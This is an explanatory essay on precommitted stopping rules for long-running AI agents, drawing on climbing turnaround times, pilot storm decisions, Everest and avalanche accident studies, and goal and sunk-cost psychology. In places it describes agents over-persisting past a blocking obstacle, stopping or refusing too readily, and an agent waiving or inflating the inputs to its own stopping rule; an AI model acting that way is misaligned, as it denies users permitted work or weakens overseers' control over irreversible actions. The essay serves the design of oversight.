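# Precommitted stopping rules for AI agents when risk rises near the end of a task

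## What is a precommitted stopping rule?

A precommitted stopping rule is a condition for stopping a task and a required response, both fixed before the task starts. The rule still applies when the goal seems close. Mountaineers use one when they set a turnaround time, the clock time at which a party must start down whether or not it has reached the summit. *Turn Around, Guys!* (Viesturs and Roberts, 2006) gives 2 p.m. as the standard turnaround time on Everest. Climbers choose the time beforehand because they expect to judge badly later, when they are tired and can see the summit.

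People who give long tasks to AI agents have a similar problem. An agent can work for hours or days with nobody watching each step, so its users have to decide in advance what should make it stop. An agent does not tire as a climber does, so the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Agents and the software around them

An AI agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to direct themselves, choosing their own steps and tools instead of following a fixed script as older software would. Some of these tasks are now very long. Anthropic reports that its Claude model worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

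An AI agent works in a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ordinary software sends the model a text containing its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

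The model therefore only produces text, and other software, called the harness, performs the action. Because the harness sits between the request and the action, it can refuse a request or end the run. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes among the harness's functions determining what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, makes control part of the definition. A system counts as a harness only if it has a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Code that rejects any command containing a deletion would meet that last condition, but an instruction asking the model to be careful would not.

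The meaning of "harness" is not settled. *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it to mean the instructions and guardrails that a model works under, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it to mean the whole software scaffolding, including the loop and tools. The wider sense is more useful for stopping rules because it includes the software that can block an action.

### A trigger, a response and a fixed date

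A stopping rule has two parts. The trigger is an observable condition, and the response is what must happen when the condition holds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact example for agents:

escalate if and only if p < τ, or a ∈ X, or c > B

The agent escalates if its estimated probability of success p is below the confidence threshold τ, if its next action a is in the set X of irreversible actions, or if the cost c exceeds the amount B it may spend on its own authority. Any one of these conditions is enough. To escalate is to hand the decision to a person.

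A stopping rule is precommitted only if someone fixes it before the task starts and whoever is pursuing the goal cannot revise it along the way. The second requirement is harder to meet. In Homer's story, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens, and ordered them not to change course whatever he did. A private resolution to sail past would not have qualified, because he could have dropped it once the singing began.

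The three conditions in the formula meet this standard to different degrees. A harness can add up costs and compare the total with B without consulting the model. It can also check each tool request against a list of irreversible actions, provided that the list is well drawn up. The probability of success is harder to check because somebody has to estimate it during the run. If the model makes the estimate, the party pursuing the goal supplies the number that determines whether to stop. A fixed threshold τ gives little protection if p can drift upward as the goal approaches.

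In *The Importance of Turnaround Times*, Robertshaw (2018) recounts leading a party to within 1,200 feet of the summit of Mount Rainier. They had 40 minutes left before their turnaround time, but at their pace the top was about two and a half hours away. Although the day was clear and the snow was good, Robertshaw turned the party around, reasoning that if being "so close" justified extending the limit once, being "even closer" would justify extending it again. The turnaround time gave Robertshaw a fixed point to reason from, but it was only partly precommitted, because Robertshaw was drawn to the summit and could also have moved the limit.

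### Abort, pause and escalate

The agent can respond by aborting, pausing or escalating. Aborting means ending the task and returning to a safe state, where the work can stay indefinitely without further harm. Pausing means holding the task where it is, and escalating means giving the decision to someone else.

An example in Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software engineers, shows the difference between aborting, pausing and escalating. A travel website has booked three flights for a customer but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. If the site aborts, it cancels the flights. If the hotel's booking system is down for a few minutes, the site can pause, keeping the flights and trying again later. If the hotel is full, the site should escalate by offering the customer a different hotel or a cancellation. Microsoft says the customer should make this choice, not the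 system.

Aborting can take work. The flights may not be fully refundable, and a step that reverses an earlier one can itself fail, sometimes so badly that a person has to repair the damage by hand. An agent that just stops sending commands has not aborted in this sense. Pausing is only as safe as the place where the agent pauses. For example, a climbing party can wait in a tent for the weather to change, but not overnight on the summit ridge.

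Escalation depends on the information the agent gives the human. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool that ends the run and files a ticket for a human. The ticket has fields for the obstacle, the evidence for it, what the agent has tried, the help it needs and the condition for resuming work. In practice, agents often combine the responses. For example, an agent may pause and escalate by sending a message and waiting for approval to continue.

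### Why the last steps can be the dangerous ones

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database overnight. The job takes 40 steps, and the last step deletes the old copy.

Google Cloud's *Database migration* divides work of this kind into phases. What a stop would leave behind depends heavily on the phase.

| Phase | What happens | What a stop leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
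| Initial load | The agent copies the existing records while staff go on using the old database | A working old database and a partial copy that someone can discard |
| Continuing migration | The agent copies the changes that staff have made since the load began | The same, with a fuller copy |
| Draining | The old database accepts no new changes while the last ones cross over | A company that cannot save anything until someone reopens the old database or finishes the switch |
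| Switchover | Staff and applications start using the new database | Two copies, with the newest changes possibly only in the new one |
| Deletion | The agent deletes the old copy | No way back, unless a backup exists |

Stopping does little harm in the first two phases, because the agent can abort, clear the new database and try again another night without the staff noticing. A rule to pause whenever something looks wrong would be a bad one during draining, when a pause does harm for as long as it lasts, and stopping after the deletion achieves nothing.

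Engineers deliberately put the irreversible step last. Microsoft advises taking such steps only after all critical validations have succeeded. A related Microsoft guide, *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, calls the point of no return the pivot transaction. Before it, the system can recover from a failure by undoing earlier steps, but afterward it can reach a consistent state only by finishing the remaining ones. This design is sensible, but it means that a long task can run safely for most of its length, with the danger concentrated in the final steps.

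*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how far a later action can reverse them. It counts an action as irreversible if no compensating action exists or if the compensation costs too much. Deleting the old copy meets that description unless someone has taken a final backup, as Google Cloud recommends. Google Cloud also warns in its guide that a company may need to return to its old database days or weeks after the switchover, when some application first uses a function that doesn't work, so a careful team would keep the old copy for a while. The agent in the example has instructions to delete it the same night, which is poor practice, but a hurried manager could easily ask for it.

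Not every task has its irreversible steps at the end. An agent that reads documents and writes a summary may never take an irreversible step, and one that sends emails along the way takes them early. The case for special care near the end applies to tasks whose irreversible steps come last.

Reserves also run down. In Sun Valley Magazine (2016), the mountaineer Ed Viesturs connects accidents on the descent with climbers who use up their reserves on the way up: "There's no plan for coming down." An agent's reserves are its budget, the maximum number of steps, attempts, minutes or tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) that a run may use. If the budget runs out during draining and the harness ends the run immediately, the company finds in the morning that its database accepts no changes. A limit on steps is a stopping rule, but it protects people only if it leaves enough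 budget to reach a safe state.

The context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can handle at once, can also run short. As Bolin explains, the text grows with every turn of the loop, and Codex replaces it with a shorter version when it passes a threshold. After that, a warning that the user gave at the start of the evening reaches the model only if the shorter version includes it. The warning is most likely to have been lost late in the task, when it matters most.

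Completion means both reaching the goal and restoring a safe state, just as a climb ends at the foot of the mountain. "Attaining the summit only constitutes half the climb," Robertshaw writes. Viesturs, who worked for years as a guide on Rainier, likewise says in the University of Washington's *Ed Viesturs* (2005) that a guide has to bring people home as well as take them up.

In the database example, the agent reaches its goal when the records are in the new database and the old copy is gone. The task is complete only if the company can also open in the morning, find every record and carry on working. The agent can reach its goal without completing the task, and there may be no visible sign of this. If the new copy lacks a tenth of the customers, the deletion command will still return a success message. The loop doesn't catch the problem either, because it ends when the model stops requesting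 tools and writes to the user. Bolin calls that final message the signal of a termination state. It is evidence that the agent has finished acting, but only weak evidence about the condition of the database.

### Two errors, and the power to override

A stopping rule can fail by letting a task continue when it should stop (a false continue) or by stopping it when it should continue (a false stop). Whether a decision was a mistake depends on what the evidence supported at the time, so the outcome can mislead. For example, a climbing party that reaches the summit three hours late and gets down unhurt has still made a false continue if the weather and its oxygen supply gave it no reason to expect a safe descent.

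Chen and colleagues built this test into their experiments with coding agents. For each run with a lasting obstacle, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough results to identify the obstacle. In one run, an agent had to repair a program whose folder only an administrator could change. By the fifth step, it had seen its edit fail, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. Only a person with higher privileges could help, so the researchers count everything the agent tried after that as over-persistence. The opposite error, which they call premature handoff, is giving up before the evidence is sufficient or before retrying a fault that a second attempt would have cleared.

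These closely resemble false continue and false stop, except that nothing blocks the agent in the database case. The agent in the locked folder could not succeed by permitted means, and error messages showed this. At step 40 of the migration, the deletion will work, and the danger is that the agent will run it on a night when it shouldn't.

An agent can also be too ready to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, treats an agent as badly calibrated if it refuses whenever an instruction departs from an earlier expectation. Anthropic notes that an agent which stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. False stops can therefore cause false continues later, when a tired user approves a request that should have been refused. How many false stops are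 worth accepting to prevent one lost database depends on how likely and how harmful each error is. For this company, a false stop before draining delays the work by little more than a night.

Any rule will sometimes be wrong, so someone may need the power to overrule it. Override authority covers both halting an agent against its plan and waiving a stopping rule that has already been triggered.

The second power is permission to carry on even when the trigger condition holds. There is a reasonable argument for this. Brian Booth, who trains trip leaders and commented on Robertshaw's account, wants leaders to know the reason for a turnaround time so they can tell whether conditions differ from those they assumed when they calculated it. A time chosen for soft afternoon snow may be too strict on a cold day.

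A person close to the goal can nearly always find some condition that differs. On Everest in 1996, the guide who had insisted on a turnaround time let it pass. In the database example, the candidates for override authority include the agent, an on-call engineer and the manager who wants the migration finished by morning. The rule is not precommitted if the agent can waive it, but if nobody can, the company must accept every false stop, including one in the middle of draining.

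## Do people take more risk as a goal gets close?

The usual argument for a precommitted rule is that people accept more danger as a goal gets close. Climbers call this summit fever, the urge to go on to the top despite signs that it is time to turn around. Pilots call their version "get-home-itis." Both names blur two claims. The first is that people near a goal go on in conditions that would have made them turn back earlier. The second is that the last part of the task is more dangerous, however carefully people act. A cluster of deaths near the summit would fit either claim.

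To tell whether people take more risk as a goal gets close, researchers have to compare how people respond to similar danger at different distances from the goal, counting those who hold back as well as those who go on. Most of the evidence comes from accident records, which leave out nearly everyone who held back or went on without an accident. One study of airline pilots comes much closer to meeting these requirements.

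### Thunderstorms on the way into Dallas

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) compared the tracks of aircraft arriving in Dallas-Fort Worth with weather radar data from the same hours. The data covered about 63 hours of thunderstorms on nine days in the spring and summer of 1997. Of about 4,300 arriving aircraft, 1,279 encountered at least one storm, for 1,952 encounters in all. Pilots flew through the storm in 1,310 encounters, about two thirds, and around it in the other 642.

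Airport radar grades rain on a scale of one to six. Air traffic controllers expect pilots to ask for a way around anything at level 3 or above, and the pilots mostly did so when they were far from the airport. Near the airport, they flew through nearly everything, including some storms at level 5. The table gives the figures for storms at level 3 or above and two other comparisons by Rhoda and Pawlak.

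| Situation | Heavy storms that pilots flew through | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km of the airport | 266 of 297 | 90% |
| Beyond 25 km | 157 of 611 | 26% |
| Another aircraft had used the route in the last 10 minutes | 344 of 610 | 56% |
| No other aircraft had done so | 79 of 298 | 27% |
| More than 15 minutes late, beyond 25 km | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Not late, beyond 25 km | 31 of 175 | 18% |

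The difference between 26% and 90% is very large, and it comes from ordinary flights, including both the pilots who turned aside and those who went on. This is good evidence that pilots behave differently near the airport. It is less clear whether they knowingly accepted more danger, because Rhoda and Pawlak did not interview them and list many other things that change in the last few minutes of a flight.

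For one thing, pilots have less room to go around a storm near the runway. An aircraft that swings wide there loses its place in the landing sequence, and may have to circle or land somewhere else. Aircraft that went around storms within 25 km of the airport flew much longer paths on average than those that didn't, while going around storms farther out added very little distance. So even a pilot whose attitude to danger stayed constant would turn aside less often near the airport.

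Pilots may also have known less about the storms, because near the ground the aircraft's radar picks up more stray echoes, the most intense part of some storms is above the aircraft, and the crew has less time to look out of the window. They knew more in other ways, because controllers near the airport pass on warnings of wind shear (a sudden change of wind that can throw an aircraft off its path) and pilots hear complaints from the crews ahead on a shared radio frequency. Some of the 266 storms may have been reasonable to fly through, given what the crew had heard.

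Rhoda and Pawlak tested whether workload or poor radar explained the result by comparing arriving aircraft that made sharp turns to line up with the runway with those that flew straight in. Sharp turns add to the crew's work and to the clutter on the radar, so if either explanation were right, the turning aircraft should have flown through a larger share of the storms they met. Within 25 km, the two groups flew through about the same share of heavy storms, 67 of 79 for the turning aircraft and 14 of 16 for the straight-in aircraft. But 16 encounters is a small sample, and the straight-in rate was so high that the turning aircraft could not have exceeded it by much.

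Lateness is clearer evidence of motive than closeness, because being late doesn't change the storm or the radar. More than 25 km from the airport, late crews flew through heavy storms about twice as often as other crews. Lateness may coincide with bad weather, since storms earlier in the flight can cause the delay and widespread storms leave fewer gaps, and the result rests on only 14 flights through storms. Still, it suggests that the pressure of running late leads crews to take more risk even when they are some way from the airport.

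The apparent effect of following another aircraft is partly an effect of distance, because arriving traffic merges into a line as it nears the runway. Within 25 km, pilots with nobody ahead flew through 22 of 51 heavy storms, and pilots with somebody ahead flew through 211 of 220. If those figures are right, closeness alone did not lead most pilots into a storm, but they are somewhat uncertain because they do not match the report's totals for the same zone. An aircraft that has just landed safely is some evidence that the way is clear, but Rhoda and Pawlak warn that wind shear can build up in the few minutes before the next one arrives.

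Pilots also turned aside about half as often after dark. In storms with a lot of lightning, they did so in 60% of encounters by day and 31% at night. Rhoda and Pawlak had reasoned that pilots should turn aside more often at night, because lightning is easier to see then. Pilots may rely on how a cloud looks in daylight. If so, people who are no more willing to take risks can still take more of them when they can't see what would have put them off.

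The report also describes what happened when crews finally stopped. An aircraft that abandons a landing has a set route for climbing away, and on several occasions severe weather filled that route while the runway was still in use. When the first crew gave up its approach, several aircraft turned abruptly left or right into very heavy rain, wind shear and even microbursts, which are small, violent downdrafts. Aborting at that point did not make them safe. A stopping rule for these flights would have had to take account of conditions on the escape route as well as the runway, and to trigger while the escape route was still open.

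### Pilots who flew into cloud

Pilots flying by sight have to stay out of cloud, where they can lose control or hit a hillside. *General aviation pilot behaviours in the face of adverse weather* (Batt and O'Hare, 2005) uses an Australian data set of 491 accident and incident reports on small aircraft that met bad weather. In 280 cases the pilot flew into cloud or similar conditions, and about three quarters of the resulting accidents killed someone. In 60 cases the pilot made a precautionary landing, putting the aircraft down early in a field or other possible site. In the other 151 the pilot avoided the weather in some other way, such as turning back.

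In 191 of the cases, Batt and O'Hare could work out how much of the planned distance the pilot had covered. These included 123 flights into cloud, of which 27.6% happened in the last fifth of the journey, more than in any other fifth, and only 12.2% in the second fifth. Pilots who avoided the weather tended to act early, with 30.6% of their cases in the first fifth. Batt and O'Hare infer that pilots become more inclined to press on as they near their destination.

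If the 123 flights were spread evenly, about 25 would fall in the last fifth. The actual figure is about 34, so the late peak amounts to only about nine extra flights. Weather could also explain the peak without any change in pilots' attitude to danger. Pilots can see the weather at the airport they are leaving and will usually stay on the ground if it is bad, but they have only a forecast for the far end of the trip, so they should run into trouble more often later in the flight.

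The early action of the pilots who avoided the weather is some evidence against this explanation, because weather that worsened only toward the destination should have made them act late too. But these were different pilots on different flights, and a pilot who turns back in the first fifth of a journey cannot fly into cloud in the last fifth. A researcher would want the hazard, which is the probability that a pilot flies into cloud on a given stretch after reaching it without having done so. Calculating it requires counting all the flights that reached each stretch in poor weather, including those that ended uneventfully and produced no report. Batt and O'Hare's figures are consistent with pilots taking more risk late in a flight, but they are only weak evidence for it.

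Their reports are more informative about the drawbacks of stopping late. Precautionary landings damaged the aircraft in 28.8% of cases, against 17.4% for flights into cloud, though flying into cloud was far more likely to kill people. A pilot who puts off choosing between inconvenience and danger therefore has to choose later between a real chance of damage and greater danger. As at Dallas, the drawbacks of stopping grow as the goal gets closer, and that alone could keep a careful person going.

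### Plan continuation errors

Aviation researchers use a more general term for pressing on, "plan continuation error", which Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, define as a decision to continue with the original course of action despite cues that conditions have changed. The definition covers landing in a worsening storm and would also cover an agent that deletes the old database after seeing that the new one is missing records.

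Much of the evidence comes from 37 airline accidents in which the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew's actions played a part. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) reports that poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them. Orasanu and colleagues report that about three quarters of these decisions were plan continuation errors, most of which occurred during approach and landing. They interpret this as a strong predisposition to "go."

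The inference is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how often crews continue in general. If 95 of every 100 crews continued to land in marginal weather, and continuing was no riskier than breaking off, about 95% of the accidents would still follow a decision to continue. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge in a note that they cannot tell how often pilots continued without harm in very similar circumstances.

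They acknowledge a second difficulty, that investigators identify the crew's error because an accident happened. An investigator who knows that an aircraft ran off a wet runway will find cues that the crew should have heeded, but might find the same cues before a landing that went well.

Incident reports help a little, since pilots also file them about flights that ended safely. Orasanu and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential reports by private and charter pilots about weather decisions. It found plan continuation errors in 35% of the reports, and in about two thirds of those, the pilots said they should have acted differently. The pilots' own judgments are better evidence than an investigator's verdict after a crash, although pilots who write such reports have usually had a fright and may judge themselves harshly.

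*Pressing the Approach* describes a NASA study of 19 accidents in which two themes were prevalent, a bias toward continuing the plan and snowballing workload. The study also concludes that almost any experienced pilot in the same situation, with the same information, would have been vulnerable to similar decisions. If that is right, the accident crews were not unusually reckless, and many other crews have probably made the same choice and landed safely, which makes the missing count of safe landings matter more. These studies establish that many serious accidents include a decision to carry on late in the flight, but not that the same crews would have turned back from similar weather an hour earlier.

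### Everest

The Everest studies record deaths but mostly not the decisions behind them. *Mortality on Mount Everest, 1921-2006* (Firth, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) identified 192 deaths above base camp among 14,138 mountaineers. Of the dead, 94 had climbed above 8,000 m. Among these, 53 (56%) died on the way down after reaching the summit, 16 after turning back below it, nine on the way up and four before leaving the final camp. Nobody knows how far the other 12 got.

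Climbers who survived had typically reached the summit between 9 and 10 a.m. The median for those who died was between 1 and 2 p.m., about four hours later. Summit fever, in which people ignore the clock because the top is in sight, could explain the delay. Firth and colleagues instead read it as a sign of profound fatigue, and suggest that many of the climbers who died had brain swelling caused by altitude. Reports on 94 of the deaths describe exhaustion in 34 cases, confusion or coma in 21 and loss of coordination in 12. On this reading, the climbers were late because they were already ill and climbing slowly. Illness might also have impaired their judgment about whether to go on, so both explanations can be true of the same person, and summit times alone are not enough to separate them.

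The standard turnaround time of 2 p.m. is a rough proxy for a climber's condition. The median summit time of the climbers who died was before 2 p.m., so at least half of them reached the top within the limit, and the rule would not have turned them back even if everyone had obeyed it. It could have helped with the others, since about a quarter of all those who died had reached the summit after 4 p.m.

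The 16 deaths after turning back also don't show whether turning back is safer, because the study has no count of climbers who turned back above 8,000 m and lived.

Sherpas offer a partial comparison because they climb to the same summit by the same routes. Between 1921 and 2006, 0.4% of them died while descending the standard routes, compared with 2.7% of the climbers who employed them or traveled with them. Sherpas have usually spent longer at altitude before the final climb, many come from families that have lived at high altitude for generations, and they are probably less likely to be climbing alone. Firth and colleagues favor explanations of this kind and say that the relative importance of each needs more study. Summit fever could also contribute to the difference, since sherpas climb as a job while the other climbers are pursuing a personal dream.

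*Updates to Mortality on Mount Everest*, by Dodge, Zheng and colleagues, extended the count to 2024. On the standard routes in spring, 42 of climbers' 1,395 descents from the summit ended in death between 1982 and 2006 (3.0%), compared with 35 of 4,506 between 2007 and 2024 (0.8%). Yet the descent's share of all deaths above 8,000 m rose from 56% between 1921 and 2006 to 67% between 2007 and 2024. The share of deaths that happen on the descent can therefore rise while the descent becomes much safer, which is a good reason to ask for death rates as well.

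Several changes may explain the improvement. Teams now fix ropes all the way to the summit, and falls accounted for four of the 60 deaths above 8,000 m after 2006, compared with 32 of the 94 before. Dodge and colleagues also mention better forecasts and oxygen equipment, more support from sherpas, and more attention to climbers who fall behind. These changes could save lives even if climbers were no more willing to turn back than before, and the study did not measure whether they were. The end of a task can become much safer without any change in how people decide, as it would in the database example if someone kept the old copy for a month.

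### Avalanches and the six traps

McCammon, who had lost a friend in an avalanche, wanted to know why experienced skiers enter slopes that look dangerous in hindsight. McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, examined 715 accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003. The suspects were six heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use without noticing. They work well in daily life and become traps when they hide a danger:

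- Familiarity: behaving on a known slope as one has behaved there before.
- Consistency: sticking to a first decision when new information counts against it.
- Acceptance: doing what seems likely to win other people's regard.
- The expert halo: crediting a leader with avalanche skills because of a good general impression.
- Social facilitation: taking more risk in front of others when confident of one's skills, and less when not.
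- Scarcity: valuing a chance more because someone else may take it, as when skiers race for untracked snow.

McCammon scored each accident by how many of seven visible danger signs were present, such as recent snowfall, a known avalanche path or an official warning. Almost three quarters of the accidents had three or more. McCammon then compared the scores of parties with and without the cues for each trap.

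Consistency is the trap most similar to summit fever. McCammon compared 253 accidents in which the party was pursuing a definite goal, or felt pressed by approaching darkness or some other constraint, with 138 in which the party was just out for fun. The committed parties had exposed themselves to significantly more danger signs. Fresh snow could have produced this result by both attracting keen skiers and loading the slopes, so McCammon checked the official danger ratings and found no difference between the two groups. This check is useful, but a rating for a whole region gives little information about one slope.

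The comparison measures how much a party wanted to reach a goal, not how close it was. A party determined to reach a pass counts as committed whether the pass is still far away or only fifty meters above. The result gives some support to the idea that parties with a goal tend to accept more danger, but it doesn't show whether the effect grows near the end.

Other parts of the study are weaker. McCammon tested six traps across four levels of training and several party sizes, and counted results as marginally significant if chance alone would produce them up to 10% of the time. Six traps and four levels of training make 24 comparisons, so two or three could pass that test by luck. The finding on goals is less exposed to this problem because it holds for the whole sample. McCammon also notes that thorough accident reports are likely to mention more danger signs and more trap cues than thin ones.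 This could make the two appear related when they are not.

Avalanche instructors widely adopted the six traps, but later researchers have objected to how instructors use them. In *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) credit McCammon with turning attention to decision-making but argue that the traps as now taught are "poorly operationalized," defined so vaguely that they have negligible value for evidence-based teaching. For example, a guide who skis a slope because it has held in similar snow for twenty years may be falling into the familiarity trap or using sound local knowledge, and an observer can't tell which from the definition before an avalanche happens.

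The study also lacks a comparison group, because every party in it had an accident. A party that sets out for a definite goal, passes four danger signs and returns safely is not in the data. If most committed parties return safely, commitment may add little to the danger. If the data included parties that turned back, the effect of a goal might look larger or smaller. The same gap affects McCammon's finding that parties with avalanche training had exposed themselves to about as many danger signs as parties without it. Training may keep many people off dangerous slopes, and those people would never enter the records. McCammon calls the conclusions preliminary and says that the victims may be unusually prone to poor decisions. Measuring the effects of commitment and training would require following parties from the start of the day, whether or not they later trigger a slide.

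## Why do some people press on and others freeze?

Most pilots near Dallas flew into heavy storms close to the runway and avoided them farther out, but radar tracks can't show why. Psychologists can look for reasons in the laboratory, where they control how far a project has got and how much it has cost. Most of this work offers explanations for why people press on: falling short of a goal feels like a loss, stopping seems to waste what they have spent, being nearly finished itself makes them want to continue, and some come to see the goal as part of who they are. An older line of research is about why someone would come close to a goal and then get stuck, neither finishing nor going back. These explanations lead to different predictions about when a person will obey a limit.

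### Falling short as a loss

*Goals as reference points* (Heath et al., 1999) argues that a goal divides outcomes into gains and losses. It draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point. In this theory, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further unit matters less as one moves away from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity).

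jasoncollins.blog's *Reference dependence* repeats an example from Heath et al. about Sally and Trish, who both usually do 25 sit-ups. Suppose that one day Sally aims for 30 and Trish for 40, and both stop exhausted at 35. They have done the same exercise, but Sally is five ahead and Trish is five short, so Trish should feel worse.

A simple formula shows why this might invite risk. Let the value of finishing x units above the goal be √x, and the value of finishing x units below it be −2√x. Someone four units short has a value of −4. For this person, an even chance of gaining or losing four units is worth about −2.8, the average of 0 and −5.7, so they take the bet even though it gains no units on average. Someone four units above the goal has a value of 2 and would turn down the same bet, because an even chance of finishing 0 or 8 above is worth only 1.4. The formula also makes the last step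 to the goal worth the most. Moving from ten short to nine short adds 0.3, while moving from one short to the goal adds 2.

Larrick, Heath and Wu (2009) tested whether goals increase risk-taking in *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making*. According to the summary in *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles than people with easier or vaguer ones. In negotiations, they made larger demands and so destroyed value. This is fair evidence that a hard goal encourages risk. It is weaker evidence for the theory's claim about the last step, because it compares people with different goals, not people at different distances from the same goal.

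*Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* tests the shape of the curve outside the laboratory, using runners' satisfaction with their finishing times. Satisfaction showed loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around the runner's goal. It also jumped at the goal itself, which prospect theory doesn't predict. A jump would give someone just short of the goal an extra reason to push. But psychologists disagree about how general loss aversion is, and satisfaction after a race is not the same as willingness to take a risk during one.

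Taking risks below a goal can also be sensible. *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals* reports experiments in which people had to reach a minimum and made close to the best possible choices. If only the minimum counts, a safe option that is certain to miss it is worth nothing. That reasoning doesn't apply to a climber below the summit, who still has a great deal to lose by going on.

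Someone just short of a goal can also falsely claim to have reached it. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds of making words from seven letters. One group had a goal of nine words a round, another had the same goal and $2 for each success, and a third was told to do its best. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine words. They believed that nobody could match these reports to their word lists, but the researchers could, because they had given each student a unique set of letters in a final round.

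On average, students with a goal claimed success in 11% of the rounds in which they had missed it, compared with 3% for students told to do their best. The rate was 8% with the goal alone and 13% when the $2 was added, so money wasn't necessary. False claims were especially common when students had narrowly missed. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this because a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit. *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, an earlier version of the paper, explains the result by treating the goal as a reference point. The students reported most of their failures honestly, but their reports were least reliable close to the goal, where a stopping rule would depend on them most.

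### Money spent and work nearly done

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that can't be recovered. Economists hold that it shouldn't affect a decision, because it is gone whether you continue or stop. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read that the competitor's plane was already on sale when an employee suggested spending $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, and only ten agreed.

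Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the money. They also asked new groups of students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already spent the money estimated 41% on average, and those who had spent nothing estimated 34%. A rule to stop below 40% would have let the first group continue and stopped the second, though the competitor's plane was better by the same amount in both stories. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimates led people to continue or whether people raised their estimates to justify continuing.

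The plane story doesn't separate the effect of being close to the end from that of money already spent, because the company that had spent the money had also nearly finished. Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might sound inferior, so they ran the second story again with a price of $10 million. Again only 10 of 60 students agreed, but they now had to pay about ten times as much as the first group to get a plane. The first group therefore had three possible reasons to go on: the money already spent, the nearness of the end, and the small remaining bill.

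Two of their other experiments involve nothing to complete, and the results are weaker. In one, a theater sold season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the discount groups, but the groups did not differ significantly over the last five. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and even the early difference was only just statistically significant.

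In the other experiment, students imagined having paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, and 33 of 61 chose a $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. But when students imagined winning their choice of the same two trips for free, 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip. They had spent nothing, so the higher price may have made the trip sound better.

In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion independently, so that a project could be barely started after spending a lot of money or nearly done after spending very little. Willingness to continue depended on how complete the project was, and the amount spent made little difference. According to *The critical point*, an article on the psychology of ending projects, Conlon and Garland concluded that earlier research may have overemphasized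 sunk cost.

In oil exploration, by contrast, drilling a dry well costs a lot and brings nobody closer to finishing. When Garland and two colleagues asked petroleum geologists to make drilling decisions in 1990, the geologists became less willing to drill again as the dry wells added up. They may have treated each dry well as evidence that the next would be dry too.

Later work suggests that sunk cost still matters alongside completion. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, proposed that both push people to continue and can strengthen each other, and the responses of 340 participants supported a combination of the two. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 results and found a moderate average sunk-cost effect of 0.50 standard deviations. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was 0.44, with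 a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62.

Roth and colleagues say their figures may include other effects, especially in decisions about continuing a project. If completion were inflating the results, studies that failed to control for such factors should have found larger effects, but they found somewhat smaller ones, and the difference was only marginally significant. Familiarity with economics didn't significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, so teaching people about sunk costs may not be enough to prevent it.

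Some tests found no sunk-cost effect. In a large field experiment in Zambia that Roth and colleagues describe, the price households had paid for a water purifier didn't affect how much they used it. In a computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to leave it. Petrov et al. studied time as a sunk cost and found no support for a prediction that people are more influenced by time they have already spent when something helps them account for it like money.

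Sunk cost probably affects some decisions, but being nearly done better explains a change that appears late, because spending accumulates throughout a task. If sunk cost is the main influence, a half-finished project that is far over budget should be hard to stop. It should be easier to stop than a cheap, nearly finished project if closeness to completion matters most.

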